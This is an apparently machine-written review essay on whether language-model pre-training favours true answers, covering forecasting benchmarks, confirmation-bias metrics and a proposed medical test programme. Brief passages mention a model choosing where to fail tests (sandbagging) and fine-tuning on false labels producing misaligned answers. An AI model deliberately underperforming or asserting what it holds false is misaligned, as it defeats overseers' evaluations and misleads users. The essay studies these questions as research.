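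A forecaster can get a low score without knowing anything about the individual questions. If one question in ten resolves to yes, always answering 10% will score 0.09. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) therefore compares models with the base rate. It also gives them only the question, so their forecasts have to come from what they have already learned.

The best-known comparisons with people allow models much more help. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts. The leaderboard allows systems to search for news, combine several models and use fine-tuning. The institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so the comparison depends on a statistical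 adjustment for differences between the questions that people and systems answered.

Half of ForecastBench's questions come from prediction markets and forecasting platforms, and entrants can see an earlier market price. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, a pseudonymous analysis, calculated how much that price contributes. The scores below use the benchmark's own index, on which, as Epoch AI explains, 100 is perfect and 50 is an uninformed guess:

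| Forecaster | Score on market questions |
|---|---|
| ForecastBench's baseline models, without the price | 51.5 |
| the same models, with the price | 68.1 |
| anyone who submits the price unchanged | 70.9 |
| superforecasters | 75.6 |
| Cassi, the leading AI system | 76.6 |

The baseline models did barely better than guessing when they weren't given the price, and when they were given it, they did worse than if they had copied it. The baseline scores are medians, so stronger models may do better. The superforecasters also answered different questions from the recent AI systems. Even so, these results suggest that most of the leading systems' skill comes from information and methods added after pre-training.

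In early 2026, the forecasting platform Metaculus ran a tournament that gives a more direct comparison, because ten professional forecasters and the bots answered the same 99 questions. The best bots' combined forecast scored 1.25 points below the professionals' combined forecast, a gap small enough to be due to chance. The gap in the previous comparison, in 2025, was 20 points. But nine of the ten professionals still outscored every individual bot. Many of the bots searched the news, so the tournament can't show what a base model would predict from its training text alone.

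### Predicting which research will succeed

Some tests of research judgement suit base models better because they don't require the model to state probabilities. *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* (2024) introduced BrainBench, which pairs the original abstract of a neuroscience paper with a version that reports an altered result. BrainBench counts the version with the lower perplexity, meaning the lower average loss per token, as the model's answer.

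The models chose the original more often than human experts did, and were right more often when the perplexity gap was large. A model further trained on neuroscience papers did even better. This is good evidence that predicting text can teach a model which findings fit the rest of a field.

The models may not reach these choices by anything like scientific reasoning. *Beyond Human-Like Processing* (2024) trained models on scientific text written backwards, and they also did very well on BrainBench. More importantly, the correct answer in this test is whatever the original paper reported. If a field tends to publish exciting results that later fail to replicate, a model that learned this tendency could score well by predicting findings that aren't true. Telling this apart from predicting true findings would require scoring models on whether independent teams could replicate the results.

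Models do much worse when asked for explicit judgements. In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026), models had to predict which of two research ideas would work better. Before training on the task, Qwen and Llama models had Brier scores of 0.25 to 0.29, no better than always answering 50%. Fine-tuning reduced the scores to between 0.16 and 0.21. The fine-tuned models had 8 billion parameters and outperformed much larger models without this training.

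*Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) found a similar weakness in the newest models. Qwen3, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 all had worse Brier scores than a constant forecast of 50%. This was partly because they used only a handful of different probabilities, which were biased away from the true base rate of 50%, so even a good ranking of the hypotheses could get a poor score. Telling the models to start from 50% helped somewhat.

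Training on a score that rewards accurate probabilities improved both the models' calibration and their ability to tell which hypotheses were correct. Only the improvement in calibration carried over to scientific fields left out of training. A developer could therefore use examples from biology to teach a model to express suitable doubt about alignment research, but this probably wouldn't teach it which alignment results to believe.

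### What truthfulness could mean in ethics

Whether a model can be truthful about ethics depends on what moral claims are. Moral realists think "eating meat is wrong" is true or false regardless of what anyone believes. A truthful model would then need to give the right answer even if nearly all its training text gave the wrong one. Relativists think the claim can be true by one society's standards and false by another's. For them, a truthful model has to apply the relevant standard and make clear which one it is.

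Expressivists hold that people who call eating meat wrong are mainly expressing disapproval. Many allow that a moral claim can be "true", but only in the sense that calling it true amounts to endorsing it. On this view, there is no independent fact for a model to discover. Error theorists agree with realists that moral claims are meant to describe facts, but deny that such facts exist. They would count both "eating meat is wrong" and "eating meat is a duty" as false.

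Each of them could therefore judge the same model differently. If it accurately reflected what people in a society think about eating meat, a relativist might consider it truthful about that society's morality, while a realist would say it had only reported opinion. All four could agree on how to score the factual claims in a moral argument, such as the claim that the death penalty deters murder.

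### Measuring reasoning without an answer key

Checking for consistency is the simplest way to test a model's reasoning without an answer key. If a model condemns a lie in one story but excuses the same lie when only the names have changed, at least one of its verdicts is wrong. But consistent answers can all be wrong too, as can the labels found by searching for a coherent set.

Researchers can also check whether several judges agree about a piece of reasoning. In *Martingale Score*, He, Shirado and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o rate how strongly each step of a model's reasoning supported a claim. Its ratings correlated at 0.88 and 0.72 with those of two people, who each rated about 20 problems, and at about 0.75 to 0.78 with those of other models. However, the judges rated only how confident the text sounded, which is easier than deciding whether an argument is good. *Martingale Score* mentions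 an experiment at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference in which two committees reviewed the same papers and their decisions correlated at only 0.58. Agreement is also weak evidence of truth when judges have learned the same misconception.

The ratings allowed He and colleagues to test a rule of rational belief, called the martingale property, under which a person's expected future belief should equal their present one. It follows from the rules of probability. For a hypothesis H and a piece of evidence E that may or may not turn up,

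$$P(H)=P(E)\,P(H\mid E)+P(\text{not }E)\,P(H\mid \text{not }E)$$

Suppose a reviewer gives a paper a 60% chance of acceptance and is about to read the authors' reply, which is equally likely to be strong or weak. If a strong reply would raise the estimate to 80%, a weak one must lower it to 40%, because the two possible estimates have to average 60%. A reviewer who expects to reach 80% whatever the reply contains should already give the paper an 80% chance.

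Confirmation bias breaks this rule, because people who lean toward a claim tend to read new material as support for it. To detect this, the researchers fitted a line to the changes in a model's belief over many questions:

$$b_{\text{later}}-b_{\text{earlier}}=M\,b_{\text{earlier}}+c+\varepsilon$$

The slope M is the Martingale Score, c is a constant and ε is the remaining variation. M is zero for a rational reasoner. If M is 0.1, a belief that starts at 80% tends to move 6 percentage points further upward than one that starts at 20%. M can be calculated without knowing the right answers.

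He and colleagues tested six models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1. The models forecast events, judged opinions from a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds, and predicted whether a conference would accept a paper. When the models reasoned step by step, M was positive in 51 of 54 combinations of model, task and prompt. It averaged 0.037 for forecasts, 0.086 for paper reviews and 0.103 for the forum opinions, so the bias was greater on the two tasks that depend more on human judgement. Telling the models to think critically hardly changed the overall average.

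In forecasting, scores further from zero on the measure were associated with worse Brier scores, which suggests that it detects a real fault in reasoning. The researchers did not establish the same link for paper reviews, and they note that acceptance decisions are a noisy standard.

A model can score near zero without reasoning well, since a model whose belief never changes scores exactly zero, however strong the contrary evidence. Errors in measuring the earlier belief push M downward, because when a judge overestimates where a model started, the next accurate rating looks like a fall. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) corrects for this by using an even earlier measurement of the belief. The style of an answer could push M upward, because if a model opens cautiously and finishes firmly, a judge may record growing confidence when only the wording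 has changed.

*DERELAB* (2026) tests for confirmation bias more directly, using logic problems with known answers. It treats the model's first answer as the prior belief, then compares how the model handles new information that supports that answer with how it handles information that weakens it. This avoids interpreting the tone of an argument, but it only works where someone can say what the new information implies, and in ethics that is often what people disagree about.

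### Average opinion, or something better

One view is that pre-training gives a model the average opinion of the people who wrote its training text, because the loss rewards predicting what they write. Another is that a model can answer more accurately than they do by combining evidence that no single person has read.

A model can beat most individual authors through averaging alone, so that result does not decide between these views. Suppose one person gives an event a 60% chance and another gives it 100%. If the event happens, their Brier scores, where lower is better, are 0.16 and 0, an average of 0.08, while their average forecast of 80% scores 0.04. If it doesn't happen, their scores average 0.68 and the average forecast scores 0.64. The average forecast's score is never worse than the average of the individual scores. To show that a model has gone beyond average opinion, a researcher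 has to compare its forecasts with the average forecast.

A market price is a reasonable estimate of that average among people who follow a question closely. Dominus found that 442 of 527 entries on ForecastBench did significantly worse than the price they could see, and that none clearly beat it after correcting for the number of tests. The best case for the second view is that models sometimes add a little to an existing forecast. In *When Do Language Models Add Value?* (2026), the best single model had a Brier score of 0.095 on 4,974 questions, worse than the 0.076 of an external forecast. Combining models with that forecast lowered its score by about 3%, so the models contributed some information that it lacked. Neither result shows how much pre-training contributed.

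In politics, the evidence favours the first view, except that models average over documents rather than people. An official article copied by hundreds of websites can count hundreds of times, while an opinion that people are afraid to publish isn't counted. BrainBench is the best evidence for the second view because models trained on the literature outperformed individual experts. But they might have done so by averaging the literature, which wouldn't remove mistakes shared across a field.

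Little evidence supports either view in ethics, because showing that a model has improved on common opinion requires a standard other than common opinion. One could train a model only on text from before the abolition of slavery and see whether reflection led it to condemn slavery more firmly than the average writer in its training data did. If it did, the model might still be repeating the abolitionists in that data, and a relativist would deny that it had discovered anything.

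## How to test whether pre-training is enough in a given subject

A laboratory that wants to rely on pre-training for true answers would have to test the subject it cares about, because results differ so much between subjects. The six steps here use medicine as the example, with mostly yes/no questions about whether a treatment or exposure affects health.

### Step 1: state the claim and the tolerated error

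The laboratory should write down what it expects before testing, because "pre-training favours the truth" and "pre-training is enough" are different claims. Suppose half the training text gives the right answer and the model gives it 62% of the time. The model favours the right answer beyond its frequency in the text, but is still wrong 38% of the time. A model that merely matches text that is 99.5% right may be good enough for many uses, even though it doesn't favour the truth.

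A claim that pre-training is enough needs to specify a set of questions and a maximum error rate, with a separate maximum for hard questions. For example, the claim might be that the base model gets fewer than 1% of neutrally worded questions about common drug interactions wrong. Or it might be that a model fine-tuned on nurses' labels still correctly answers at least 90% of the questions the nurses got wrong.

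In medicine, the answer key could come from systematic reviews of clinical trials, with each answer dated. About half the claims should be true, so that a model that denies everything doesn't score well. The wording also needs checking. Huang and Cai had one model rewrite their factual claims and another label them blind, and kept only the claims where the label matched the reference answer. This removes ambiguous claims, but it can also remove misconceptions that fooled the labelling model, which are the claims the test needs most. For medical claims, people who can consult the reviews should do the blind labelling instead.

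### Step 2: count the true and false answers in the training text

Counting requires a model whose training text is public, such as Pythia, trained on the Pile, or OLMo, trained on versions of Dolma. Researchers can search these corpora with infini-gram, which counts exact strings, or with What's In My Big Data, which finds documents that contain chosen keywords. *Infini-gram mini* (2025) describes a version of exact search for internet-scale text.

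Jia, Sontag and Agrawal (2025), in *Diagnosing our datasets*, did this for 12 disputed medical claims. For each one, they found the documents that contained both keywords, such as "vaccines" and "autism", and collected up to 100 in which the words stood within 200 characters of each other. GPT-4o then classified each document as supporting the claim, opposing it or neither. For a false claim, frequency matching gives the true answer the probability

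$$q=\frac{n_{\text{against}}}{n_{\text{support}}+n_{\text{against}}}$$

Here are six of their claims, with the counts for Dolma and the value of q that follows from them:

| Claim | Documents in support, of those that take a side | Estimated number in support | Predicted probability of the true answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magnet therapy treats arthritis | 66% | 330 | 34% |
| Fluoride causes cancer | 61% | 5,000 | 39% |
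| The Gerson diet treats cancer | 52% | 7,200 | 48% |
| Vaccines cause autism | 31% | 46,000 | 69% |
| Ivermectin treats Covid | 30% | 27,000 | 70% |
| Vaccines contain microchips | 4% | 330 | 96% |

The claims about magnets and fluoride had the most one-sided support across the corpora, and none of the three models with public training text denied either of them. The models' tendency to repeat a claim also followed the share of documents supporting it more closely than the number of supporting documents, as frequency matching would predict. Dolma has about nine times as many documents that blame vaccines for autism as blame fluoride for cancer, but it has far more that reject the vaccine claim. This evidence is only suggestive, since there were just 12 claims and all three models had gone through post-training.

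The prediction can be wrong for several reasons. If 50 of the sampled documents take a side, chance alone gives q a standard error of about seven percentage points. Jia and colleagues also found many duplicated and low-quality documents, and a laboratory has to count each copy as many times as the model was trained on it. The public corpus may also differ from the training data. *Who Put the I in AI?* notes that Dolma v1.7 is only a proxy for the mixture of text used to train OLMo 2. Exact string searches miss paraphrases, and keyword searches miss documents that imply an answer without using the keywords.

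The wording of the question matters too, because a leading question such as "How does chelation therapy treat cancer?" suggests that its author believes the claim. Jia and colleagues asked four general-purpose models neutral and leading questions. The models supported the false claim in 10% of answers when asked whether there was any evidence for it, and in 31% when the question assumed it was true. A laboratory should therefore estimate q separately for neutral and leading contexts. If it used one estimate for both, a model that matched frequencies perfectly would seem to favour the truth on neutral questions and falsehood on leading ones.

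### Step 3: compare the base model with the prediction

The laboratory then asks the base model the same questions, using a checkpoint from before the developers added any instruction data. It should sample answers at temperature 1, because a lower temperature favours the most common answer. For questions with many possible wrong answers, such as the right dose of a drug, it can instead use the share of sampled answers that are correct.

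To judge whether a score differs from the prediction by more than chance, it can compute

$$z=\frac{\sum_i x_i-\sum_i q_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i q_i(1-q_i)}}$$

where x_i is 1 if the model answers question i correctly and 0 if not, and q_i is the predicted probability of a correct answer. Suppose there are 400 questions and q_i is 50% for all of them. Frequency matching predicts 200 correct answers, with a standard error of 10. A score of 62% means 248 correct answers, which is 4.8 standard errors above the prediction. Chance would produce a gap that large less than once in a million tests.

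This calculation assumes the counts are exact. If GPT-4o had misread enough documents that the correct prediction was 58%, the same score would be only 1.6 standard errors above it, and asking more questions would not correct the mistake. People should therefore check a sample of the classifications, especially those of documents that describe a false claim at length before rejecting it.

To show with 95% confidence that a model's error rate is below 1%, a laboratory needs the model to answer about 300 independent questions without a mistake. A model that is wrong on exactly 1% of questions would answer n of them without a mistake with probability 0.99ⁿ, which first falls below 5% at n = 299. If the model makes one mistake, the laboratory needs 473 questions in total. Even a model with a true error rate of 0.5% would get through 299 questions without a mistake only 22% of the time.

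### Why correlated errors break both calculations

Both calculations assume that a mistake on one question says nothing about the next. But a model that has learned that antibiotics cure viral infections will probably be wrong about colds, flu and most sore throats together. If 400 questions fall into groups of m related questions, and answers within a group have a correlation of ρ, the test is worth only about

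$$n_{\text{effective}}=\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent questions. With 40 groups of ten and a correlation of 0.5, that is 73. The standard error grows from 2.5 to 5.9 percentage points, and the 62% score is now 2.0 standard errors above the prediction instead of 4.8.

Having several questions test the same belief weakens the error-rate test more. Suppose 300 questions cover 30 beliefs, ten questions each, and the model always gets all ten right or all ten wrong. A perfect score then counts as only 30 independent correct answers, which shows with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 9.5%. A single false belief outside the sample could still affect a whole area of practice.

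Coherent errors are correlated almost by definition, so these calculations are most misleading in the cases where a bias toward truth matters most. The remedy is to sample beliefs instead of questions, and to compute the uncertainty from whole groups of questions that test the same belief. In the worst case that UK AISI considers, an advanced model chooses where to fail, and no sample size helps.

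### Step 4: train on text where the truth is common, balanced or rare

A score above the prediction on real text might come from documents that the search missed. To rule this out, the laboratory can write the text itself. It could invent diseases and drugs and continue pre-training copies of a base model on six corpora, in which the truth makes up 80%, 50% or 20% of the answers and the errors are either random or coherent. A model that only matches frequencies would give the true answer 80%, 50% or 20% of the time, with either kind of error.

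*The Future of Facts* (2026) uses invented facts of this sort, such as a cure called Hoibalbali for a disease called Blue Striped Axzazari, because it is hard to estimate how often a real fact appears in the training data, even with full access to it. The paper trains models on paraphrases of each fact, then tests whether they can name the cure, confirm it and reject a wrong one. A model might pass one of these tests and fail another, so the laboratory should run all three.

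In an invented world, "true" has to mean more than "chosen by the experimenter". One could make the true answers follow from a rule, such as "every drug that blocks a certain enzyme lowers fever", and add trial reports and dosing instructions that fit it. The coherent error would be a rival rule, perhaps that these drugs raise fever, stated just as consistently but contradicted by the trial reports. A second set of corpora should swap the roles of the two rules and rewrite the trial reports to match. If the model prefers the same rule in both sets, it is responding to something other than the rule's truth, such as its similarity to real medicine.

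The corpora should differ only in the errors. *Where Knowledge Collides* creates a matched control by deleting one of each person's two conflicting biographies, so that another copy of the model can train on the same people without conflict. In *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, Konstantin Krestnikov drew the problems and the random errors from one stream of random numbers, so two of his conditions ended up with different problems, and he could not be sure that the networks had learned the underlying mathematics equally well. He recommends fixing the problems in advance and recording the full probabilities as well as their ratios. Training on a corpus with no errors shows how high the score can go.

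The test also needs enough text. *Believe It or Not* found that implausible facts take more documents to implant, so a model trained on too few might seem to resist a falsehood that it has not learned yet. Each corpus also needs several training runs with different random seeds, because asking one network 400 questions measures that network, not the effect of the corpus.

### Step 5: fine-tune on labels with human errors

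The next test is whether a model fine-tuned on flawed labels gives the correct answer or the labeller's answer. The laboratory needs labels with systematic mistakes, made by real or simulated people, and an answer key from a separate source. For example, nurses who trained before a guideline changed might label 2,000 claims about drug doses, with the current guideline as the answer key.

Overall accuracy cannot settle the matter. Suppose the nurses would get 300 of 400 test questions right, which is 75%. Two fine-tuned models could both score 75% as well:

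| | Correct where the nurses are right (300) | Correct where the nurses are wrong (100) | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model that follows the nurses | 270 | 30 | 75% |
| Model that makes its own mistakes | 225 | 75 | 75% |

Only the questions that the nurses get wrong show the difference, so the test should include many of them, and the laboratory should report the results on those questions separately.

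The laboratory can also look at where the model's errors fall. *Error-Type-Aware Loss Reweighting for Robust Named Entity Recognition with Noisy LLM Labels* (2026) trained a network to find names in text, using labels from a language model. When the network missed a name, the language model had also made an error in that place 79% of the time. When the network found a name but gave it the wrong type, the figure was 55%. A model trained on another model's labels may inherit some kinds of error much more than others. But the same passages may be hard for both models, so the laboratory should fine-tune another copy on correct labels and see how many of its errors fall in the same places.

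The answer key must be independent of the people who labelled the training data. In an experiment in *The Achilles Heel of AI* (2025), models seemed to perform well even when up to 25% of their training labels were wrong, as long as the validation labels contained the same mistakes.

It also helps to know what the model could answer before fine-tuning. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) considers how a 60% accurate model could reach 75% after training on the labels of a 70% accurate teacher. One explanation is that the two models have different knowledge, so the paper measures how similar student and teacher are before training, for 12 pairs of models on 15 tasks. Without such a measurement, a laboratory might credit pre-training with knowledge that came from the labels.

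### False-label arms and shuffled labels

The experimenter should train one copy of the model on true answers and another on false answers to the same questions. The base model should assign about the same probability to the false answers as to the true ones. If the second copy learns its answers as quickly as the first and generalizes from them as widely, the experiment gives no evidence of a bias toward truth.

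The laboratory can reach opposite conclusions about this copy depending on whether it tests written answers or multiple-choice probabilities. In *Knowingly Wrong*, Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3.6-27B on increasingly wrong answers about mathematics, trivia, cooking and sports, with correct answers as a control. The models trained on wrong answers then gave wrong answers in their own words, but they still assigned higher probabilities to the true answers on multiple-choice questions.

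Training on false labels can also have side effects. In the mathematics experiment, the share of misaligned answers to unrelated questions was 4% after training on mildly wrong answers and over 60% after training on the most wrong ones. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues attribute this to training a model to assert what it still represents as false. That would fit the finding that training on wrong guesses about bloggers' gender had no such effect, since a model presumably holds weaker beliefs about those. But the researchers made the worst answers by repeatedly asking a model for something even more wrong, so the strangeness of the text could also have contributed.

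A second experiment gives better evidence because it kept the false fact the same and changed only how it was presented. On 11 of 12 facts, documents that told a coherent story in which the fact was true caused less misalignment than documents with instructions to assert it. The two sets of documents also differed in wording, so this experiment does not isolate the effect of belief either. A laboratory should present true and false labels in the same way, and check the false-label copies for harmful behaviour on other subjects.

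Another copy should train on the same questions, with the same labels shuffled among them at random. Even randomly labelled examples helped the base models that Shrivastava and colleagues tested, so an improvement after fine-tuning may come from learning the answer format. The difference in performance between the human-labelled copy and the shuffled one shows how much the labels themselves contributed. A fourth copy could train on correct labels with random errors added, as many as the nurses made, to show how much the pattern of the nurses' errors matters.

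### Knowledge checks and leaked questions

A wrong answer is evidence of a bias only if the model could have given the right one. Huang and Cai used a separate panel of claims with known answers to check what their models could tell apart, including a test with negated claims. A laboratory could count a question as answerable only if the model accepts a claim, rejects its negation and picks the right answer from a list. It should report results for the answerable questions, to measure bias, and for all questions, because a wrong answer is just as bad for a patient when the model could not have given the right one.

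A probe gives another check after fine-tuning. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned models to make systematic errors only when the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. Bob serves as an artificial labeller whose mistakes are all known. Their best probe recovered 89% of the gap in AUROC between truthful and untruthful contexts, and 75% on questions harder than the ones it was trained on. A model that answers like the nurses may therefore still represent the truth. If it does, better elicitation might help where more pre-training would not.

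Leakage is a separate problem. The training text has to contain the medical facts, but it should not contain the test questions with their answers. Exact search can find verbatim copies. Jia and colleagues searched for ten random sentences from one of their test sets and found none, but that only shows that less than about 26% of the set has leaked. Searching for every item takes little more effort, but exact search still misses translations and paraphrases, so newly written questions are safer.

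The programme should also include a task that no model could solve from pre-training alone, such as Wen and colleagues' task of ranking poems by whether they mention the sun. If a method scores above chance on this task without being told the rule, information about the answers has leaked into the experiment.

### Step 6: repeat over checkpoints, sizes and prompts

Wen and colleagues found sudden switches during pre-training, so the laboratory should test several checkpoints close together as well as some far apart. Testing several model sizes would show whether a preference grows with size. Asking each question neutrally, with leading wording, and with an answer the user endorses would show how easily a prompt overrides the preference.

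Five checkpoints, three sizes and four prompts make 60 combinations. At the usual 5% threshold, about three would show a preference by chance even if none existed, so the laboratory should choose its main comparison in advance. Whether pre-training is enough depends more on the worst combination users could encounter than on the average. Asking the same 400 questions in all 60 combinations gives 24,000 answers but still covers only 400 questions.

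### Subjects where nobody can check the answers

A laboratory interested in alignment research, or in diseases that doctors don't yet understand, has no answer key to check a model against. It can run the programme only on a substitute subject that has one, and then has to argue that the result carries over.

One substitute is a set of questions that experts can answer and the supervisors cannot. UK AISI calls this sandwiching, where a person working with a model tries to match someone with greater expertise. For example, general practitioners could label claims about rare metabolic diseases, and specialists could provide the answer key. This uses real text and real human mistakes. But the specialists have published their answers, so a model may have been trained on them, which could not happen with a question that nobody has answered. UK AISI also warns that tasks people can oversee may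 be unusually easy for alignment methods. The answer key will also contain any misconceptions the specialists share.

Testing a model on questions that time will resolve, such as the results of clinical trials still running, avoids leakage completely. However, the results take time to arrive, and there may be few trials. With 100 independent results, the standard error of the measured accuracy is up to five percentage points. A wrong forecast may also reflect missing information or bad luck. Many questions never get such a clear answer, including which of two explanations for a set of results is better.

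Artificial subjects give the most control, because the experimenter knows which statements in the text are true and which are false. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) describes an "inductive bias probe", which adapts a model to synthetic data from a known set of rules and examines how it extrapolates. In lattice problems and the board game Othello, the models had only weak biases toward the rules that generated the data. But an artificial subject has no journals, cranks or centuries of related observations unless someone invents them, so mechanisms that depend on this background may be missing. The experimenter's choice of rules can also decide the result.

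A substitute should at least have the difficulties of the real subject. Canavan and colleagues recommend test sets with distracting features, questions that have no answer, and lopsided proportions of true and false. They warn that without these, a method can pass its tests and then fail unnoticed in use, because nobody has the labels that would reveal the failure. Lopsided proportions can matter a great deal. When 99% or all of the unlabelled command sequences were safe, no unsupervised method separated safe from malicious ones with an AUROC above 0.75.

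The three substitutes have different weaknesses, so agreement between them would be better evidence than a large result on one. If a model followed the truth in an artificial subject but followed the labeller in the specialists' subject, the laboratory should trust the second result more, because that test contains real human errors.

### What each outcome would mean

| Outcome | What it implies |
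|---|---|
| The base model matches the counted frequencies | No preference beyond frequency; adequate only where the text is right often enough |
| It exceeds them against random errors but not coherent ones | A limited bias; not enough where people share misconceptions |
| It exceeds them against coherent errors too, even with 20% true text | Strong support for a bias toward truth, but the error rate may still be too high |
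| It makes no mistake on 300 independent hard questions, in every condition tested | Supports adequacy at a 1% limit for questions like these |
| It passes at some checkpoints or prompts and fails at others | Refutes adequacy, unless developers can select and fix the conditions |
| After fine-tuning, it gives true answers where the labellers are wrong | Supports resistance to faulty supervision |
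| It follows the labellers, but a probe still finds the truth | Refutes adequacy for this training; better elicitation might help |
| Shuffled labels work as well as human ones | The labels' content added nothing measurable |
| False labels are as easy to learn and spread as far as equally improbable true ones | Evidence against a bias toward truth |
| It fails the knowledge check | Refutes adequacy, but says nothing about bias |

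### Which steps researchers have carried out

Nobody appears to have run the whole programme in any subject. Researchers have carried out most of the steps separately, usually on different models and subjects:

| Step | Closest existing work | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Tolerated error | safety arguments such as UK AISI's | a stated limit for a particular subject |
| Corpus counts | Jia and colleagues, on 12 medical claims | more claims, and counts for each wording |
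| Comparison with frequency | Krestnikov, on synthetic mathematics | the same comparison on real text |
| Controlled corpora | Krestnikov; *Where Knowledge Collides* | a subject with rich background text |
| Faulty labels | Mallen and colleagues; Wen and colleagues, with five annotators | systematic human errors with a known pattern |
| Checkpoints, sizes and prompts | Wen and colleagues; Huang and Cai | corpus counts for the same questions |

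Neither experiment on faulty labels fills the gap. In one, the five annotators were close to guessing. In the other, Mallen and colleagues know exactly which mistakes their labeller, "Bob", makes, but they designed those mistakes themselves, and pre-training gave the model no basis for associating them with anyone called Bob.

The easiest gap to close is probably the missing comparison with frequency in medicine. Jia and colleagues have already published counts for Dolma, and the base versions of OLMo are public. Someone could test those base models on the same 12 claims and a matching set of true claims, then compare the answers with the predicted probabilities. Twelve claims are too few to establish a preference of ordinary size, but testing them would show whether the counting method works well enough to extend to several hundred.
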